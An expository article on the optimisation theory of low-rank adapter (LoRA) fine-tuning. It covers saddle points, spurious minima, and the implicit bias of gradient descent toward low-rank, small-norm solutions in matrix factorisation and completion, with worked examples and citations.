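# Implicit bias toward low-rank, small-norm solutions in low-rank adapter training, and whether it avoids spurious minima

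## What are low-rank adapters, spurious minima and implicit bias?

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) is a way to fine-tune a large neural network that uses fewer computing resources than full fine-tuning. Fine-tuning takes a model already trained on a large body of general data and trains it further on a smaller dataset for a particular purpose. Full fine-tuning adjusts all of the model's weights, while LoRA freezes them and learns a correction to some of the weight matrices. Each correction is a product of two thin matrices, so there are far fewer numbers to train. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method, and *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* (Li, Zhang and Giannakis, 2026) describes it as the standard approach for fine-tuning large models.

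The product form makes the training problem harder in theory. Training uses gradient descent, which computes the loss (a number that measures the model's error on the training data), takes a small step in the direction in which the loss falls fastest, and repeats. Gradient descent can settle at a point where the loss is lower than at all nearby points but still much higher than at the best point. Multiplying two unknown matrices together can create such points. In practice, LoRA rarely seems to stop at one. A popular explanation is that the training procedure is inherently biased toward simple, small corrections, which is where the good solutions are thought to be.

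### The adapter and its starting point

Let $W_0$ be a frozen weight matrix with $m$ rows and $n$ columns. LoRA replaces it with

$$W = W_0 + X, \qquad X = AB^{\mathsf T},$$

where $A$ is $m \times r$ and $B$ is $n \times r$. The matrix $X$ is the adapter update, and the number of columns $r$ is the adapter rank. Training changes only $A$ and $B$, which together hold $(m+n)r$ numbers in place of $mn$. For a square matrix of side 4,096 and $r = 16$, that is 131,072 numbers where full fine-tuning would train about 16.8 million. Optimisation researchers knew this way of writing a matrix long before LoRA, under the name Burer–Monteiro factorisation, and much of the theory of adapters comes from that older work.

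Keeping $r$ small only makes sense if a low-rank matrix can approximate the weight change a task requires. Hu and colleagues conjectured that it can. On GPT-3, a model with 175 billion parameters, they found that a rank of one or two could be enough for matrices whose full rank is 12,288. LoRA cut the memory needed to train GPT-3 from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes. On a standard set of language-understanding tasks, RoBERTa-large averaged 89.0 with 0.8 million trainable adapter parameters and 88.9 when all 355 million parameters were fine-tuned.

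Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* compared ranks from 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning on Llama 3 and Qwen3 models. High-rank adapters followed nearly the same learning curve as full fine-tuning. Low-rank adapters followed it until a point that depended on the rank, then fell behind. In reinforcement learning, where each training episode carries much less information, even rank-1 adapters kept up with full fine-tuning.

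Much of what follows depends on the standard starting point. Hu and colleagues fill $A$ with random Gaussian numbers and $B$ with zeros, so that $X = 0$ and the model begins where pretraining left it. They write the product as $BA$, with the zero factor on the output side; transposing the weight matrix gives the form used here. They also multiply the product by a fixed constant, which one can fold into $A$. Hugging Face's *LoRA*, the documentation of a widely used software library, gives the same default, except that the random numbers are uniform.

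If both factors start at zero, gradient descent never changes them. Let $f(X)$ be the loss as a function of the update $X$. The gradient with respect to $A$ is $\nabla f(X)\,B$ and the gradient with respect to $B$ is $\nabla f(X)^{\mathsf T}A$, so both gradients are zero when both factors are zero. *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics* (2024) makes this point and notes that either factor could be the non-zero one. With $A$ random and $B$ zero, the first step of gradient descent changes only $B$.

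### Measuring how simple an update is

Any matrix stretches space by different amounts in different directions, and its singular values are those amounts, listed from largest to smallest. Take

$$X = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The matrix $\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix}$ multiplies the direction $(1,1)$ by 4 and the direction $(1,-1)$ by 2, so its singular values are 4 and 2. The rank is the number of non-zero singular values, here 2. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared singular values, $\sqrt{16+4} \approx 4.47$. The nuclear norm is the sum of the singular values, 6.

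The Frobenius and nuclear norms both measure a matrix's size, but only the nuclear norm also depends on how many directions that size is spread across. A rank-one matrix with Frobenius norm 4.47 also has nuclear norm 4.47, while a rank-two matrix with the same Frobenius norm and two equal singular values has nuclear norm 6.32. Penalising the nuclear norm therefore pushes toward matrices that use few directions.

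Rank is a brittle measure for trained matrices because a singular value of 0.0001 adds as much to it as a singular value of 4. Stable rank, the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared largest singular value, is barely affected by such tiny values. The matrix above has rank 2, but its stable rank is $20/16 = 1.25$, so it effectively has little more than one direction. *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank* applies this measure to adapters because the nominal rank $r$ is a poor guide to the number of directions that training uses.

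A rank-one adapter cannot equal this $X$. The closest one in Frobenius norm keeps the stronger direction and drops the other, so all four of its entries equal 2.

### What a product does to the loss

The smallest possible adapter has $m = n = r = 1$, so that the update is a single number $x$. Suppose the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(x-1)^2$. This is a bowl with its bottom at $x = 1$, and it is convex, meaning that the straight line between two points on its graph never dips below the graph. Now write $x = ab$ and train $a$ and $b$:

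$$g(a,b) = \tfrac{1}{2}(ab-1)^2.$$

The points $(1,1)$ and $(-1,-1)$ both have zero loss, but the origin, halfway between them, has loss $\frac{1}{2}$. A convex function can't be larger at a midpoint than at both endpoints, so the problem is no longer convex, even though the loss as a function of $x$ hasn't changed.

The gradient of $g$ is $\big(b(ab-1),\; a(ab-1)\big)$. It vanishes at the origin and all along the curve $ab = 1$, where the loss is zero. The origin is a saddle, meaning that the loss falls in some directions and rises in others, so it is not a local minimum. Moving from the origin along $a = b = t$ changes the loss to $\frac{1}{2}(t^2-1)^2$, which is lower for small nonzero $t$, while moving along $a = -b = t$ changes it to $\frac{1}{2}(t^2+1)^2$, which is higher.

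One step of gradient descent with step size $\eta$ multiplies the sum $a+b$ by $1+\eta(1-ab)$ and the difference $a-b$ by $1-\eta(1-ab)$, so near the origin the sum grows and the difference shrinks. The only starting points from which training converges to the origin are those on the line $a+b=0$. The standard start $(a_0, 0)$ is off that line whenever $a_0 \neq 0$, so training does not converge to the origin.

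With $\eta = 0.1$ and $a_0 = 0.01$, the sum needs at least 49 steps to reach 1. With the same $\eta$ and $a_0 = 10^{-6}$, it needs at least 145.

Gradient flow is the limit of gradient descent as the steps become infinitely small, so that the weights move along a smooth path. A stationary point is a point where the gradient is zero. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, and a negative eigenvalue means that the loss curves downward in some direction. A stationary point is called a strict saddle if it has such a direction and a second-order stationary point if it doesn't. The origin in the example is a strict saddle because its Hessian has eigenvalues $1$ and $-1$.

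Every local minimum is a second-order stationary point, but the converse is false. For example, the first and second derivatives of $x^3$ are both zero at $x = 0$, which is not a local minimum. *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too* (2025) uses this function to show that gradient descent can get stuck at a saddle that is not strict. If it starts between 0 and 1 with a step size of at most $1/3$, it converges to zero.

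A spurious minimum is a local minimum that is not a global one. The one-number loss has none, but two-by-two matrices are enough to produce one. Take the convex loss

$$f(X) = \tfrac{1}{2}(x_{11}-1)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(x_{22}-0.9)^2 + x_{12}^2 + x_{21}^2$$

and a rank-one adapter. The best it can do is to set $x_{11} = 1$ and everything else to zero, for a loss of 0.405. Setting $x_{22} = 0.9$ and everything else to zero gives 0.5, and that point is a local minimum too. To raise $x_{11}$ by a small amount $t$ from there, a rank-one matrix must also switch on the off-diagonal entries, because rank one forces $x_{12}x_{21} = x_{11}x_{22}$. The gain is about $t$ and the cost is at least about $1.8t$. Nothing is wrong with $f$ here; the trap comes entirely from the rank restriction. A second column in $A$ and $B$ lets $x_{11}$ rise by itself, and the trap disappears.

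### Where gradient descent ends up

Two theorems about general loss functions underlie most of the theory of adapter training. In *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers*, Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues (2016) proved that plain gradient descent has zero probability of converging to any given strict saddle. The theorem assumes that the loss is twice continuously differentiable and that its gradient is Lipschitz, meaning that some constant $L$ limits how fast the gradient can change. It also assumes a constant step size below $1/L$ and a starting point drawn from a distribution with a density over the whole space of weights.

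The proof generalises the example of the line $a + b = 0$. Near a strict saddle, the points from which gradient descent converges to it lie on a surface of lower dimension than the space, and so have zero volume. A step size below $1/L$ makes each step reversible, so we can run training backwards from that surface to find every starting point that reaches it. Each backward step maps a set of zero volume to another set of zero volume, so a random start has zero probability of being one of these points.

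If, in addition, all the saddles are strict, there are only countably many of them, and the run converges, then it converges to a local minimum.

Ge, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *Escaping From Saddle Points*, studied stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the gradient from a random sample of the data, and added a random push of fixed length in a uniformly random direction to each gradient. They proved that with step size $\eta$, and up to logarithmic factors, about $1/\eta^2$ steps bring the weights within a distance of order $\sqrt{\eta}$ of some local minimum, with high probability. The theorem assumes that the loss is bounded and smooth, with a Hessian that also changes smoothly. It also assumes that every point has a sizeable gradient, has clearly negative curvature in some direction, or lies close to a local minimum around which the loss is strongly convex, meaning that it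 curves upward in every direction.

Adapter losses do not meet these conditions as they stand. Strong convexity fails because the minima of a product are never isolated. For example, the one-number loss is flat along the curve $ab = 1$, which passes through $(1,1)$. For matrices, $AR$ and $BR^{-\mathsf T}$ give the same update as $A$ and $B$ for any invertible $R$. Weight decay, which shrinks all trained weights a little at every step, removes the flat directions that come from rescaling but not those that come from rotation, so some remain when $r \geq 2$.

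The result of Lee and colleagues also doesn't apply directly, because it assumes that one constant $L$ bounds the curvature everywhere, and the curvature of $(ab-1)^2/2$ grows without limit as $a$ and $b$ grow. *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016) extended the theorem to losses without a global Lipschitz constant and to critical points that form a continuum. *A non-autonomous center-stable set theorem for saddle avoidance in optimization* (2026) proved a version for step sizes that change during training.

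The standard initialization sets $B$ to exactly zero, so the possible starting points form a set of zero volume in the space of weights. A result that holds for almost all starting points could therefore still fail on this set. In the one-number example, a direct check settles whether it does. In general, one would have to add a little noise to $B$ or prove a result specific to this set. This gap in the proof looks like a technicality more than a real danger.

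Adam seems the more serious problem. Hu and colleagues trained their adapters with this optimiser, which rescales each weight's step using a running average of past gradients and is still among the most common choices for language models. *Convergence rates for the Adam optimizer* (2024) found that Adam typically converges to zeros of a function called the "Adam vector field", not to points where the gradient of the loss is zero. *Adam symmetry theorem* (2025) reports that this holds in great generality whenever Adam converges. So a classification of second-order stationary points only approximately describes where Adam ends up.

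Gradient descent can avoid a saddle in the limit and still spend a very long time near it, as *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (2017) showed. However, *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently* (2017) proved that with small random perturbations, gradient descent finds a second-order stationary point almost as fast as it would otherwise find a first-order one.

The direct guarantees for gradient descent on the adapter loss itself are weaker. *On the Convergence of Stochastic Low-Rank Adaptation* (Wang, Liu and Lui, 2026) showed that on the order of $\epsilon^{-4}$ steps are enough to reach a point where the gradient is no larger than $\epsilon$, whereas the earlier bound was exponential in $\epsilon^{-2}$. But the gradient is also small at a saddle, and at the standard starting point if $A$ is small. In the one-number example with $a_0 = 0.01$, the gradient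 has length 0.01 before training begins, so the starting point already meets the criterion for $\epsilon = 0.01$ even though the loss is still $\frac{1}{2}$.

Papers on the adapter loss mostly do not address these gaps. Jang, Lee and Ryu (2024), in *LoRA Training in the NTK Regime has No Spurious Local Minima*, quote both theorems informally and conclude that it is enough to show that every second-order stationary point is a global minimum. This is a reasonable working assumption. It reduces the question to which second-order stationary points the loss has and which of them training reaches.

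### Implicit bias, and the argument in three steps

Explicit regularisation and implicit bias can both lead training to one solution rather than another. Explicit regularisation changes the loss, for instance by adding a penalty on large weights. Weight decay is an example, at least for plain stochastic gradient descent, where it amounts to adding $\frac{\lambda}{2}(\|A\|_F^2 + \|B\|_F^2)$ to the loss, which in turn acts as a penalty on the nuclear norm of $X$. Implicit bias is a preference among solutions with the same loss that comes from the training procedure alone.

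Suppose the loss on a two-by-two matrix $X$ is $\frac{1}{2}(x_{11}-1)^2$. Every matrix with $x_{11} = 1$ has zero loss, whatever its other three entries are. Gradient descent on $X$ starting from zero never changes those entries, so it ends at the zero-loss solution with the smallest Frobenius norm, which has rank one. If one of those entries starts at 7 instead, it stays at 7. The bias therefore depends on both the algorithm and the starting point, which is why much of the discussion of LoRA focuses on the fact that $X$ starts at zero.

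The literature on adapters often doesn't distinguish implicit bias from explicit regularization. Kim, Kim and Ryu (2025), in *LoRA Training Provably Converges to a Low-Rank Global Minimum or It Fails*, use "implicit bias" for the joint effect of zero initialization and weight decay, although their loss also includes weight decay as an explicit penalty. Their argument for why LoRA training succeeds has three steps.

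1. Good minima are low-rank and small. Full fine-tuning has a best update whose rank, the target rank $r_\star$, is no larger than the adapter rank $r$. It is small because the pretrained model needs only a modest change.
2. Bad minima are high-rank and large. A spurious minimum of the adapter loss uses all $r$ directions to a substantial degree and lies far from zero.
3. Training favours low-rank, small updates. It begins at $X = 0$ and weight decay holds it back, so it is likely to reach a good minimum and unlikely to reach a bad one.

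Kim and colleagues assume the claim about good minima and support it with measurements on two models. They prove the claim about bad minima, given assumptions about the curvature of the loss. They argue for the claim about training with an experiment and partial results from simpler settings, and leave a more rigorous analysis to future work. Even so, *When pre-training hurts LoRA fine-tuning* (2026) cites several studies for the idea that starting the adapter at zero steers training toward regions containing global minima.

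*Tight Sample Complexity for Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) argues that the usual implicit-bias arguments do not apply to LoRA, because matrices of limited rank form a curved, non-convex set. It bases this objection on a result that estimation error grows in proportion to the adapter rank $r$, even when $r$ exceeds the rank the task needs. That result bears much more on how well an adapter performs on new data than on which minimum training finds.

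The argument depends on the condition $r \geq r_\star$ in its first step. In the two-by-two example, the best unrestricted update has rank 2 but the adapter has rank 1, and the resulting bad minimum is a small matrix of rank 1. An adapter that is too narrow for its task can therefore have the kind of bad minimum that the argument rules out when the condition holds.

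## Why does gradient descent on a product of matrices favour low rank?

The claim that adapter training favours low-rank updates starts from a calculation about a single number. Take the one-number adapter $\sigma = ab$ again, but with a target $s > 0$, so that the loss is $\frac{1}{2}(\sigma - s)^2$. Under gradient flow the two factors change at the rates

$$\dot a = (s-\sigma)\,b, \qquad \dot b = (s-\sigma)\,a,$$

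where a dot means the derivative with respect to training time. The difference $a^2 - b^2$ never changes, because $a^2$ and $b^2$ both grow at the rate $2(s-\sigma)ab$. Suppose it is zero and both factors are positive, so that $a = b$. Researchers call this a balanced start. Then $a^2 + b^2 = 2\sigma$, and

$$\dot\sigma = (s-\sigma)(a^2+b^2) = 2\sigma(s-\sigma).$$

If we trained $\sigma$ directly, its rate of change would be $s - \sigma$. Starting from zero, it would reach half its target $s$ at time $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, whatever the target was. Training the product instead multiplies that rate by $2\sigma$, so a value near zero hardly moves. While it is small, it grows like $e^{2st}$, so values with larger targets grow at a faster exponential rate.

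### How far apart the singular values rise

The equation has an exact solution. From a start $\sigma_0$ between zero and $s$,

$$\sigma(t) = \frac{s}{1 + \left(\frac{s}{\sigma_0} - 1\right)e^{-2st}}, \qquad t_{1/2} = \frac{\ln\left(\frac{s}{\sigma_0} - 1\right)}{2s},$$

where $t_{1/2}$ is the time at which $\sigma$ reaches half its target. Now take a matrix with two singular values to learn, 4 and 1, and start both at the same size.

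| Start $\sigma_0$ | Half-time for $s=4$ | Half-time for $s=1$ | Weaker value when the stronger reaches 99% of its target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 1.9 | 6.9 | 0.00014 |
| 0.1 | 0.46 | 1.1 | 0.47 |

From the tiny start, the stronger value is within 1% of its target and the weaker one is still below 0.01 between times 2.5 and 4.6, so the product is effectively a rank-one matrix. From a start of 0.1, this never happens, because the weaker value is almost halfway to its target by the time the stronger one is within 1% of its own.

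With a smaller initial value $\sigma_0$, each singular value rises later, but going from 1% to 99% of its target $s$ still takes about $4.6/s$. The gap between the half-times of two singular values grows in proportion to $\ln(1/\sigma_0)$. For targets of 4 and 1, the stronger value reaches 99% before the weaker one reaches 1% if $\sigma_0$ is below about 0.0003. For targets of 4 and 3.8, $\sigma_0$ would have to be below about $10^{-78}$, so real training learns nearly equal singular values together.

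The standard adapter start is unbalanced, with $b = 0$ and $a = a_0$. The rate is then $(s-\sigma)\sqrt{a_0^4 + 4\sigma^2}$, which is positive even at $\sigma = 0$. The product grows linearly at first, and once it is well above $a_0^2$ it follows the balanced curve for a start of $a_0^2/4$. The same separation therefore appears if $a_0$, the size of the random factor, is small enough, and it is clearer for smaller $a_0$.

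### From numbers to matrices

Let the loss be $f(X) = \frac{1}{2}\|X - M\|_F^2$ for a target matrix $M$. If the initialization is balanced and the singular vectors of $A$ and $B$ line up with those of $M$, gradient flow splits into a separate copy of the equation above for each singular value. The singular vectors don't line up at a random initialization, but they soon do if the initialization is small.

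Near $X = 0$ the gradient hardly changes, so we can treat $G = -\nabla f(0)$ as a constant, and the factors follow $\dot A \approx GB$ and $\dot B \approx G^{\mathsf T}A$. Along a singular direction of $G$ with singular value $g$, part of the factors grows like $e^{gt}$ and the rest shrinks, just as the sum $a+b$ grew and the difference $a-b$ shrank in the one-number example. The strongest direction outgrows the next by a factor of $e^{(g_1-g_2)t}$, so the factors align with it. *Towards Resolving the Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Matrix Factorization* (Li, Luo and Lyu, 2020) compares this with power iteration, which finds a matrix's top eigenvector by repeatedly multiplying by the matrix. This step doesn't require a simple loss, so it also holds for a language model as long as $X$ stays small.

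Chou, Gieshoff and colleagues (*Gradient Descent for Deep Matrix Factorization*, 2021) proved a version for ordinary gradient descent with finite steps, starting every factor at a small multiple of the identity matrix. In one run, the target was a 200-by-200 matrix with three non-zero eigenvalues, 10, 5 and 1. They tracked the nuclear norm divided by the largest singular value, a smooth stand-in for rank. This ratio started at 200, because all the singular values were equal. It then fell to about 1 and rose through plateaus that matched the ratios for the target's best rank-one, rank-two and rank-three approximations, which are 1, 1.5 and 1.6.

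The factors in that set-up are identical ($a = b$), so their product can never turn negative, and gradient descent leaves it at zero for every negative eigenvalue of the target. Making one factor slightly smaller than the others was enough to recover the whole spectrum. Adapters avoid this problem because one factor is initialized randomly and the other at zero.

*Understanding Incremental Learning with Closed-form Solution to Gradient Flow* (Min and Vidal, 2025) shows how small the start must be for these plateaus to appear when it doesn't line up with the target. The result is for symmetric products $X = UU^{\mathsf T}$, where the flow has an exact solution. For each $k$, the paper gives a time window in which $X$ is within a chosen error of the best rank-$k$ approximation of the target. These windows exist if the target's non-zero singular values are all different and the start is small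 enough relative to the ratios between them. The theorem does not cover adapters, because it requires $U$ to have at least as many columns as rows, while an adapter has two different factors with far fewer columns than rows. Min and Vidal do outline an extension to unequal factors.

In directions where the target is zero, the equation becomes $\dot\sigma = -2\sigma^2$, with solution $\sigma_0/(1+2\sigma_0 t)$, so a tiny $\sigma$ stays close to its initial value instead of vanishing. This fits what *Implicit Bias in Matrix Factorization and its Explicit Realization* (2025) found when completing rank-three matrices with a full-width product. Gradient descent gave only approximately low-rank matrices, whose singular values fell off faster when training started closer to zero.

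### The nuclear-norm conjecture

In the examples so far, training ends at $M$, whatever its rank, and the low-rank stage is temporary. A lasting preference for low rank can only appear when many matrices have zero loss. The standard test is matrix sensing, where the goal is to recover a low-rank matrix from a limited number of linear measurements. Matrix completion is the special case in which each measurement reveals one entry. Researchers usually give the factors enough columns to represent any matrix, so that any preference for low rank comes from training and not from a cap on the rank.

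Gunasekar and colleagues noticed in 2017 that gradient descent from near zero tends to find low-rank solutions to these problems. They considered gradient flow that starts with the product equal to $\alpha W_{\text{init}}$, where $W_{\text{init}}$ is a fixed full-rank matrix, and runs to the end. They conjectured that if the final matrix converges to a zero-loss matrix as $\alpha$ shrinks to zero, then that limit has the smallest nuclear norm of all the zero-loss matrices. This was a natural guess because minimising the nuclear norm is a well-known convex method for finding low-rank solutions.

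They proved it when the measurement matrices $G_i$ are symmetric and commute, meaning that $G_iG_j = G_jG_i$ for every pair. *Understanding Untrained Deep Models for Inverse Problems* (2025) sets out the argument. Commuting symmetric matrices share one set of eigenvectors, so in that basis everything is diagonal. From a start of $\alpha I$, the $k$-th eigenvalue of $X$ is

$$x_k = \alpha\, e^{2c_k}, \qquad c_k = \sum_i \nu_i g_{ik},$$

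where $g_{ik}$ is the $k$-th eigenvalue of $G_i$ and $\nu_i$ is the accumulated error on measurement $i$. As $\alpha$ goes to zero, $x_k$ can only stay above zero if $c_k$ grows like $\frac{1}{2}\ln(1/\alpha)$. Divide every $c_k$ by that quantity. In the limit the result is 1 for the eigenvalues that survive and at most 1 for all the others. These are exactly the optimality conditions for making the sum of the eigenvalues as small as possible, and for a matrix with no negative eigenvalues that sum is the nuclear norm.

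Commuting is a strong assumption. In matrix completion, for example, the measurement matrix for a diagonal entry doesn't commute with the one for another entry in the same row.

### Rank instead of norm

Arora, Cohen and colleagues questioned the conjecture in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization* (2019). They looked at products of any number $L$ of matrices and at how each singular value of the product moves. With a balanced start, the rate is

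$$\dot\sigma = L\,\sigma^{2-2/L}\,\gamma,$$

where $\gamma$ is the strength of the loss's downhill pull along that singular direction. Setting $L = 1$ gives direct training, in which size doesn't matter. Setting $L = 2$ gives the factor $2\sigma$ from before, and larger $L$ holds small values back even more. Arora and colleagues found that extra factors strengthen the tendency toward low rank and often improve recovery. A preference that changes with depth in this way is hard to describe with any one norm, and they conjectured that for every norm there are observations for which a small start does not lead to the smallest value of it.

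This account assumes gradient flow and a balanced start. Shin and Yun (2026), in *Implicit Bias and Loss of Plasticity in Matrix Completion*, add that the claim that depth widens the gaps between singular values is not fully formal, since it assumes that the singular vectors have already settled. Adapters have two factors, the depth at which the effect is present but weakest.

Razin and Cohen went further in 2020 with a two-by-two completion problem, which Razin (2024) reprints in *Understanding Deep Learning via Notions of Rank*. The zero-loss matrices are

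$$X = \begin{pmatrix} w & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

with $w$ free. The determinant is $-1$ for every $w$, so the two singular values always multiply to 1. The nuclear and Frobenius norms are smallest at $w = 0$, where both singular values equal 1. As $|w|$ grows, the singular values approach $|w|$ and $1/|w|$, and the matrix gets ever closer to rank one relative to its size. Here a small norm and a low rank are incompatible.

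The singular-value dynamics determine which of them wins. In a balanced product, each singular value changes at a rate proportional to its own size, or more slowly with more factors, so it can't reach zero in finite time and the determinant keeps its initial sign. If that sign is positive, then $x_{11}x_{22} > x_{12}x_{21}$ throughout training. As the loss falls, $x_{12}x_{21}$ approaches 1 and $x_{22}$ approaches 0, so $x_{11}$ must grow without limit. By the time the loss is 0.0001, $x_{11}$ is at least 70. A random start has a positive determinant half the time, and starting closer to zero doesn't change the sign.

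Every norm of the matrix goes to infinity while the matrix approaches rank one. This does not strictly contradict the 2017 conjecture, which only covers cases where the matrix converges to a finite limit. The proof assumes that the loss reaches zero, which Razin and Cohen proved only for two factors starting from a multiple of the identity. For other cases, they relied on experiments.

### Greedy low-rank learning

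Li and colleagues supplied an actual counterexample, along with a replacement for the nuclear-norm rule. They take a convex loss $f$ over symmetric matrices with no negative eigenvalues, write $X = UU^{\mathsf T}$, and describe an algorithm called greedy low-rank learning:

1. Start with $X = 0$ and no columns in $U$.
2. Compute the top eigenvalue of $-\nabla f(X)$. If it is zero or negative, stop, because $X$ is already a global minimum.
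3. Otherwise take the corresponding eigenvector $u$ and add a tiny column $\sqrt{\epsilon}\,u$ to $U$.
4. Run gradient descent on all the columns of $U$ until the gradient vanishes, then go back to step 2.

With the target $M = \mathrm{diag}(4, 1)$ and the squared loss, $-\nabla f(0)$ equals $M$. The first column grows along the first axis until $X = \mathrm{diag}(4,0)$. The residual is then $\mathrm{diag}(0,1)$, so the second column grows along the second axis, and the algorithm stops at $M$. Step 4 trains all the columns, including the old ones, whereas earlier greedy methods kept the directions they had already picked fixed and only adjusted their weights.

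They claim that gradient flow from a vanishingly small initialization follows this algorithm's path. It spends a long time near a rank-one matrix, escapes along the top eigenvector of $-\nabla f$ there, spends a long time near a rank-two matrix, and so on until it reaches a global minimum. The power-iteration argument explains this when applied at each stopping point instead of only at zero. On a 20-by-20 matrix completion problem with a rank-three target and 30% of the entries observed, gradient descent followed the algorithm's path more closely with smaller initializations, across 20 random seeds.

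For the first stage, Li and colleagues prove this whenever the top eigenvalue $\mu_1$ of $-\nabla f(0)$ is positive and strictly larger than the next, $\mu_2$, and the starting product $X_0$ has some component along the top eigenvector. The distance between the two paths at any fixed time is then at most a constant times $\|X_0\|_F^{p}$, with $p = (\mu_1-\mu_2)/(3\mu_1-\mu_2)$. With eigenvalues 4 and 1, $p$ is $3/11$, so making $X_0$ 10,000 times smaller tightens the bound by a factor of only about 12. The later stages need further assumptions, including that the matrix where the flow lingers is a local minimum among matrices of its own rank, and that the flow arrives there with some component along the next escape direction.

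The first stage of greedy learning is enough to refute the nuclear-norm conjecture. Suppose we reveal only the entries $x_{13} = 1$, $x_{14} = R$ and $x_{23} = R$ of a four-by-four symmetric matrix, together with their mirror images, for a large number $R$. The rank-one matrix $vv^{\mathsf T}$ with $v = (1, R, 1, R)$ fits these entries and has nuclear norm $2R^2 + 2$, the smallest of any rank-one fit. A rank-two matrix with nuclear norm $4R$ also fits them. For $R = 100$, the norms are 20,002 and 400. Greedy learning begins by growing a single column, and it stops there because every non-zero rank-one stationary point in this problem has zero loss. Gradient flow from a vanishingly small initialization therefore ends at the rank-one matrix, whose nuclear norm is about 50 times that of the rank-two fit.

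That disproves the general conjecture. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that low-rank recovery still holds under the restricted isometry property, which requires the measurements to roughly preserve the size of every low-rank matrix. Shin and Yun point out that this property fails even for some two-by-two matrix completion problems in which gradient descent finds a low-rank answer.

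The greedy description is better supported than the nuclear-norm rule, but it is still incomplete. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) recovers the same algorithm from a more general account of how networks learn features, but states as a conjecture that a two-layer linear network learns one rank at a time. *Gradient Flow Dynamics and Implicit Bias of Diagonal Linear Networks* (2026) cites a result that the greedy behaviour doesn't carry over to networks whose factors are all diagonal, although those are a special case of matrix factorisation. Greedy learning also doesn't guarantee a good outcome for an adapter with few columns, because the strongest direction at the start may not be part of the best low-rank update.

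### The size and rank of the start

All of this depends on starting near zero. In *Limitations of Implicit Bias in Matrix Sensing*, Eftekhari and Zygalakis (2021) generated a 30-by-30 symmetric target of rank two and took 240 random measurements of it, about half the number needed to determine an arbitrary symmetric matrix. They ran gradient descent on $UU^{\mathsf T}$ from starts with Frobenius norm 0.001, 1 and 1,000. The error against the true matrix grew with the size of the start, and gradient descent from the largest start failed to recover the target.

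Low-rank initializations also gave smaller errors than high-rank ones at every initialization size, with a slight difference at 0.001 and a considerable one at 1. They also proved that gradient flow recovers the target exactly from an initialization that isn't close to zero, provided that its rank is low but at least the target's, it is no larger than the target in a suitable sense, and its training error is already fairly small. The number of measurements needed grows with the rank of the initialization.

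This is mildly encouraging for adapters. The factors of a rank-16 adapter have only 16 columns, so they are low-rank from initialization, whereas most of the theory above uses full-width factors and relies on a tiny initialization to compensate. But the theorem assumes symmetric matrices and random measurements, and fine-tuning has neither.

### How the observations connect

In matrix completion, the pattern of visible entries can remove gradient descent's bias toward low rank, however small the initialization. Bai, Zhao and Zhang (2024), in *Connectivity Shapes Implicit Regularization in Matrix Factorization Models for Matrix Completion*, call a pattern connected if any visible entry can be reached from any other by moving between visible entries that share a row or column. In their experiments on every three-by-three pattern, gradient descent from small random initializations found a lowest-rank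 completion when the pattern was connected but not otherwise.

A two-by-two matrix with only its diagonal visible shows why. Write $a_i$ and $b_i$ for the rows of $A$ and $B$, so that $x_{ij} = a_i \cdot b_j$. The visible entry $x_{11}$ involves only $a_1$ and $b_1$, and $x_{22}$ involves only $a_2$ and $b_2$. Training therefore solves two separate problems, and nothing turns $a_1$ and $a_2$ toward each other, which is what rank one would require. Suppose both visible entries equal 1 and both factors start at

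$$\alpha\begin{pmatrix} 1 & \tfrac12 \\ \tfrac12 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The rows grow in length but keep their directions. The hidden entries end up equal to the cosine of the angle between the two rows, which is 0.8, and the singular values are 1.8 and 0.2. None of these values depends on the scale $\alpha$. Shin and Yun proved this independence for a family of such starts, with equal visible entries in square blocks along the diagonal. The adapter start, with $B = 0$ and a small random $A$, has the same problem. The hidden entries again end up near the cosine of the angle between the first two rows of $A$, which is usually close to zero if the adapter has many columns.

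If the two visible entries share a column instead, both $a_1$ and $a_2$ move along $b_1$, and training couples them. Shin and Yun bound how far each $a_i$ ends up from the direction of $b_1$. When both visible entries equal 1 and $b_1$ starts small, at most about $1.4\,\|A_0\|_F^2$ of the squared length of $a_i$ lies off that direction, where $A_0$ is the starting value of $A$. For $\|A_0\|_F = 0.1$, that is 1.4%. If $A$ starts at exactly zero, the result has rank one however large $B$ is.

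Bai and colleagues show how finely the outcome depends on the pattern by adding one entry at a time to a three-by-three matrix:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & ? \\ 3 & ? & ? \\ ? & ? & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & ? \\ 3 & 4 & ? \\ ? & ? & 5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & ? \\ 3 & 4 & ? \\ 6 & ? & 5 \end{pmatrix}.$$

For the matrix with four visible entries, gradient descent found neither the lowest rank nor the lowest nuclear norm. With the 4 added, it found the lowest nuclear norm but not the lowest rank. Adding the 6 as well connected the pattern, and gradient descent then found the lowest rank but not the lowest nuclear norm. They proved that gradient descent finds the lowest nuclear norm for all disconnected patterns like the middle one, in which each connected group of visible entries fills a complete block, provided that the final matrix exists and has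 zero loss. The 2017 conjecture therefore holds in a setting that its original proof did not cover, since these measurements don't commute. Their low-rank theorem is weaker because it assumes that training reaches the best matrix at each rank along the way, and they leave open why connected patterns make that happen.

The greedy algorithm also behaves differently from gradient flow on disconnected patterns. Both first reach the same rank-one matrix, but this matrix is not a local minimum among rank-one matrices, although the greedy theory assumes it is. From there, the greedy algorithm fills the hidden entries with zeros, while gradient descent ends at values that vary with the random seed.

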